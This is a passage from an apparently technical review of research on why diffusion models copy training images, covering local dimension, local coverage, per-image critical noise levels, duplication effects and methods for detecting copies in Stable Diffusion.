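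Wide directions disappear first, even though they carry the most visible differences between pictures, because a fixed number of training points leaves larger gaps along them than along narrow directions. As the noise falls, it becomes too small to bridge the larger gaps while still bridging the smaller ones. The network is then left with separate points along the wide directions but still varies smoothly along the others. At still lower noise, the remaining dimensions disappear too, and only single training points are left.

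Achilli and colleagues then looked for the same loss of dimension in networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, faces and churches. For each collection they used up to 38 training sets, ranging from two images to the whole collection, and estimated the dimension at one very low noise level. The estimate was stable for training sets of about 10,000 images or more, declined gradually between 10,000 and 1,000, and approached zero below 1,000. Between 10,000 and 1,000 images, the generated churches and CIFAR-10 pictures looked foggy and washed out, but the generated faces did not.

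The gradual decline is good evidence that copying does not set in all at once, but the size of the training set may not be the only cause. According to Bonnaire and colleagues, copies begin to appear after about 300 training steps per picture. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for 500,000 steps, so they would begin to copy when the training set had about 1,700 pictures or fewer. This size is within the range where the dimension fell, though the two studies used different networks. The estimates describe the neighbourhood of a single point in pixel space, so they cannot show which images a network copies first.

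### Coverage adds up dimension over scales

Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, start from how many training images are near a given point. Their local coverage is the share of the distribution's mass within a radius h of an image, which is M(h) in the notation used for local dimension. With N training images, you should expect about N · M(h) of them within that radius. They prove, for a simplified model in the limit of very many pixels, that there is a sharp threshold at

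M(h) = 1/N.

The simplified model estimates the density by putting a small ball around every training image, which resembles what a diffusion model would learn if it fitted its training set perfectly. Above a critical ball size, the balls around many training images overlap and the density is smooth, but below that size the density breaks up into separate peaks, one per training image, and the model copies those images.

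Local dimension is the slope of log M(r) against log r, so log M(h) is minus the area under the curve of local dimension against log r, from h up to a radius R that contains everything. Coverage therefore depends on the dimension at every scale above h, not only at h. Suppose one image has local dimension 4 at every radius below R, and a second has dimension 16 between R/2 and R and dimension 2 below R/2.

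| | Local dimension at R/10 | Share of mass within R/10 | Expected neighbours among 100,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 |
| Second image | 2 | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.06 |

The second image has the lower dimension at radius R/10, but it is the one without neighbours, so the model would copy it. If you know the dimension at only one scale, you can easily be wrong about which image the model would copy.

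Ross and colleagues associate copying with low dimension in the trained model. The relation also shows that this is consistent with more copying in high-dimensional regions of the data, which is expected because images there usually have poor coverage. When a model copies an image from such a region, it learns a dimension near zero even though the true dimension is high.

To test the theory, Merger and Goldt trained U-Nets on subsets of CIFAR-10 and of a collection of celebrity portraits. They measured how isolated each training image was by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The same network produced both copies and new pictures, and it copied isolated images more often. This tendency weakened as the training set grew.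 When they replaced the generated pictures with held-out photographs, there was almost no trend, so distances between photographs alone don't explain it.

The pattern also held for groups of pictures. Aeroplanes and ships in CIFAR-10 resemble each other more than cars and trucks do, probably because of their blue backgrounds, and the networks copied them less. Portraits with hats vary more than portraits without, and the networks copied them more. In a mixture of MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks copied the digits less than the photographs. This last result is hard to explain if a low true dimension leads to copying, because digits have far fewer dimensions than photographs.

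However, copying changed gradually with isolation instead of jumping at a threshold. Merger and Goldt suspect this is because real images have a finite number of pixels. Distance in pixel space may also be the wrong measure, since a network can represent some images as closer together than they are in pixel space.

### A critical noise level for each image

Every perfectly fitted training image has local dimension zero at a small enough scale, so it is more useful to measure the largest scale at which this holds. *From Modes to Memories* (López Amado, Fumero and Locatello, 2026) does this for individual images by fixing a noise level σ, giving the denoiser a clean image, and repeatedly feeding its output back in. The image stays nearly unchanged at low σ but drifts away at high σ, first towards a blurred average of similar images and eventually towards the average of all images. The critical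 noise level is the largest σ at which the image stays close to the original.

For a denoiser that fits its training set perfectly, a short calculation shows roughly where this happens. Suppose an image appears m times among N training images, and the others are all at distance d from it. The denoiser's output is a weighted average, in which each copy of the image has weight 1 and every other image has weight e^(−d²/(2σ²)). The image holds its place as long as m is greater than N · e^(−d²/(2σ²)), which gives a critical noise level of about

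d / √(2 ln(N/m)).

This is the coverage condition with m in place of 1. Doubling the distance doubles the critical noise level. With 50,000 training images, having a hundred copies of an image instead of one raises the critical noise level by only 32%.

Trained networks don't fit their data perfectly, so López Amado and colleagues changed the training data and measured the effect. In one experiment, they repeated 64 CIFAR-10 images between 2 and 800 times in the training set. A third of the 50,000 images the network then generated were copies of these 64. The median critical noise level was 0.14 for images that appeared once, about the same as for held-out images, and between 1.04 and 1.43 for images with eight or more copies. In a network trained without the extra copies, the same images had levels between 0.12 and 0.27. From 8 to 800 copies, the level rose by a factor of only 1.38.

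A second experiment varied how unusual the added images were. The researchers added a few pictures to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, some of them similar photographs and others house numbers or coloured handwritten digits, and then generated 100,000 pictures from each network. An added picture of any kind appeared among these only if the training set had about eight copies of it. The critical noise level was unusually high once the training set had eight copies of a photograph, four of a house number or one of a handwritten digit. A network can therefore store a rare image that it almost never generates. How often it generates an image depends on the image's share of the training set, while how firmly it stores the image also depends on the image's distance from the others.

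In the third experiment, only the number of training images changed. The table compares the median critical noise levels of the trained networks with those of a perfect fit to the same data.

| Training images | Trained network | Perfect fit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.67 | 7.84 |
| 2,000 | 0.24 | 6.11 |
| 50,000 | 0.056 | 4.93 |

As the training set grows, the critical noise level for a perfect fit hardly changes, because adding images brings neighbours closer very slowly. The network's level falls by a factor of 83. The geometry of the data therefore sets an upper limit on how strongly a network can memorise an image, and none of the 1,047 training images examined exceeded it. How close the network gets to that limit depends mostly on its training. With 2,000 training images, only 4 of 50,000 generated images were copies, yet in a random pair of one training and one held-out image, the critical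 noise level was higher for the training image about 90% of the time.

### Whether dimension adds to distance and duplication

The two 2026 studies of distance are consistent with each other and leave little for the true dimension to explain. Handwritten digits show this most clearly. When the training set contained thousands of other digits, networks copied digits less than they copied photographs. When a single digit was added to a collection of photographs, it was the image the network memorised most strongly. The digits had low dimension in both cases, but the number of similar images nearby differed. The two studies measured slightly different outcomes, since the first counted generated copies and the second measured how strongly a network memorised an image.

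But distance and duplication may not explain everything. López Amado and colleagues also divided the network's critical noise level by that of the perfect fit, to correct for the effect of distance and copies on that fit. The correction is only partial, because doubling the distance raised the level about fourfold in trained networks but only twofold in the perfect fit. For pictures with the same overall brightness values, this ratio was still 3.1 times as high for handwritten digits as for photographs from CIFAR-100, and 2.2 times as high for house numbers. Pope and colleagues estimated that digits have the lowest dimension of the three, followed by house numbers and then CIFAR-100. Low dimension might therefore make an image easier to store at a given distance, although distance itself could still account for part of the difference. It is just as plausible that a network trained on photographs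 has learned nothing that helps it denoise a digit, so it can reduce its error only by storing the digit. Neither study estimated the dimension around individual images, so they can't separate these explanations.

Dimension is more useful for finding copies after training. López Amado and colleagues tested detectors on Stable Diffusion with 70 images that it reproduces fully, 24 that it reproduces partly and 94 ordinary training images. One version of their score compares the critical noise level with and without the caption, separately for each part of the picture. It ranked a copied image above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time. A simpler 2024 method by Wen and colleagues, which measures how much the caption changes the network's output, did slightly better. Kim and Lee show that this change approximates a difference in curvature, so the simpler method also roughly measures how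 many dimensions the caption removes.

One earlier finding doesn't fit the coverage account. Guth and colleagues' networks, trained on separate photographs, agreed last on the most probable pictures, which have the lowest-dimensional neighbourhoods. High probability density means good coverage at small distances, so the networks should have agreed on these pictures first. The reason may be that agreeing on a probability is a stricter test than not copying. Around a small object on a white background, the probability falls steeply in thousands of directions, so a slight error in where the surface lies changes the log probability greatly. Around a picture of gravel, few directions are steep, and the same error changes it very little. Two networks could therefore disagree about the probability of a plain picture without either having copied it.
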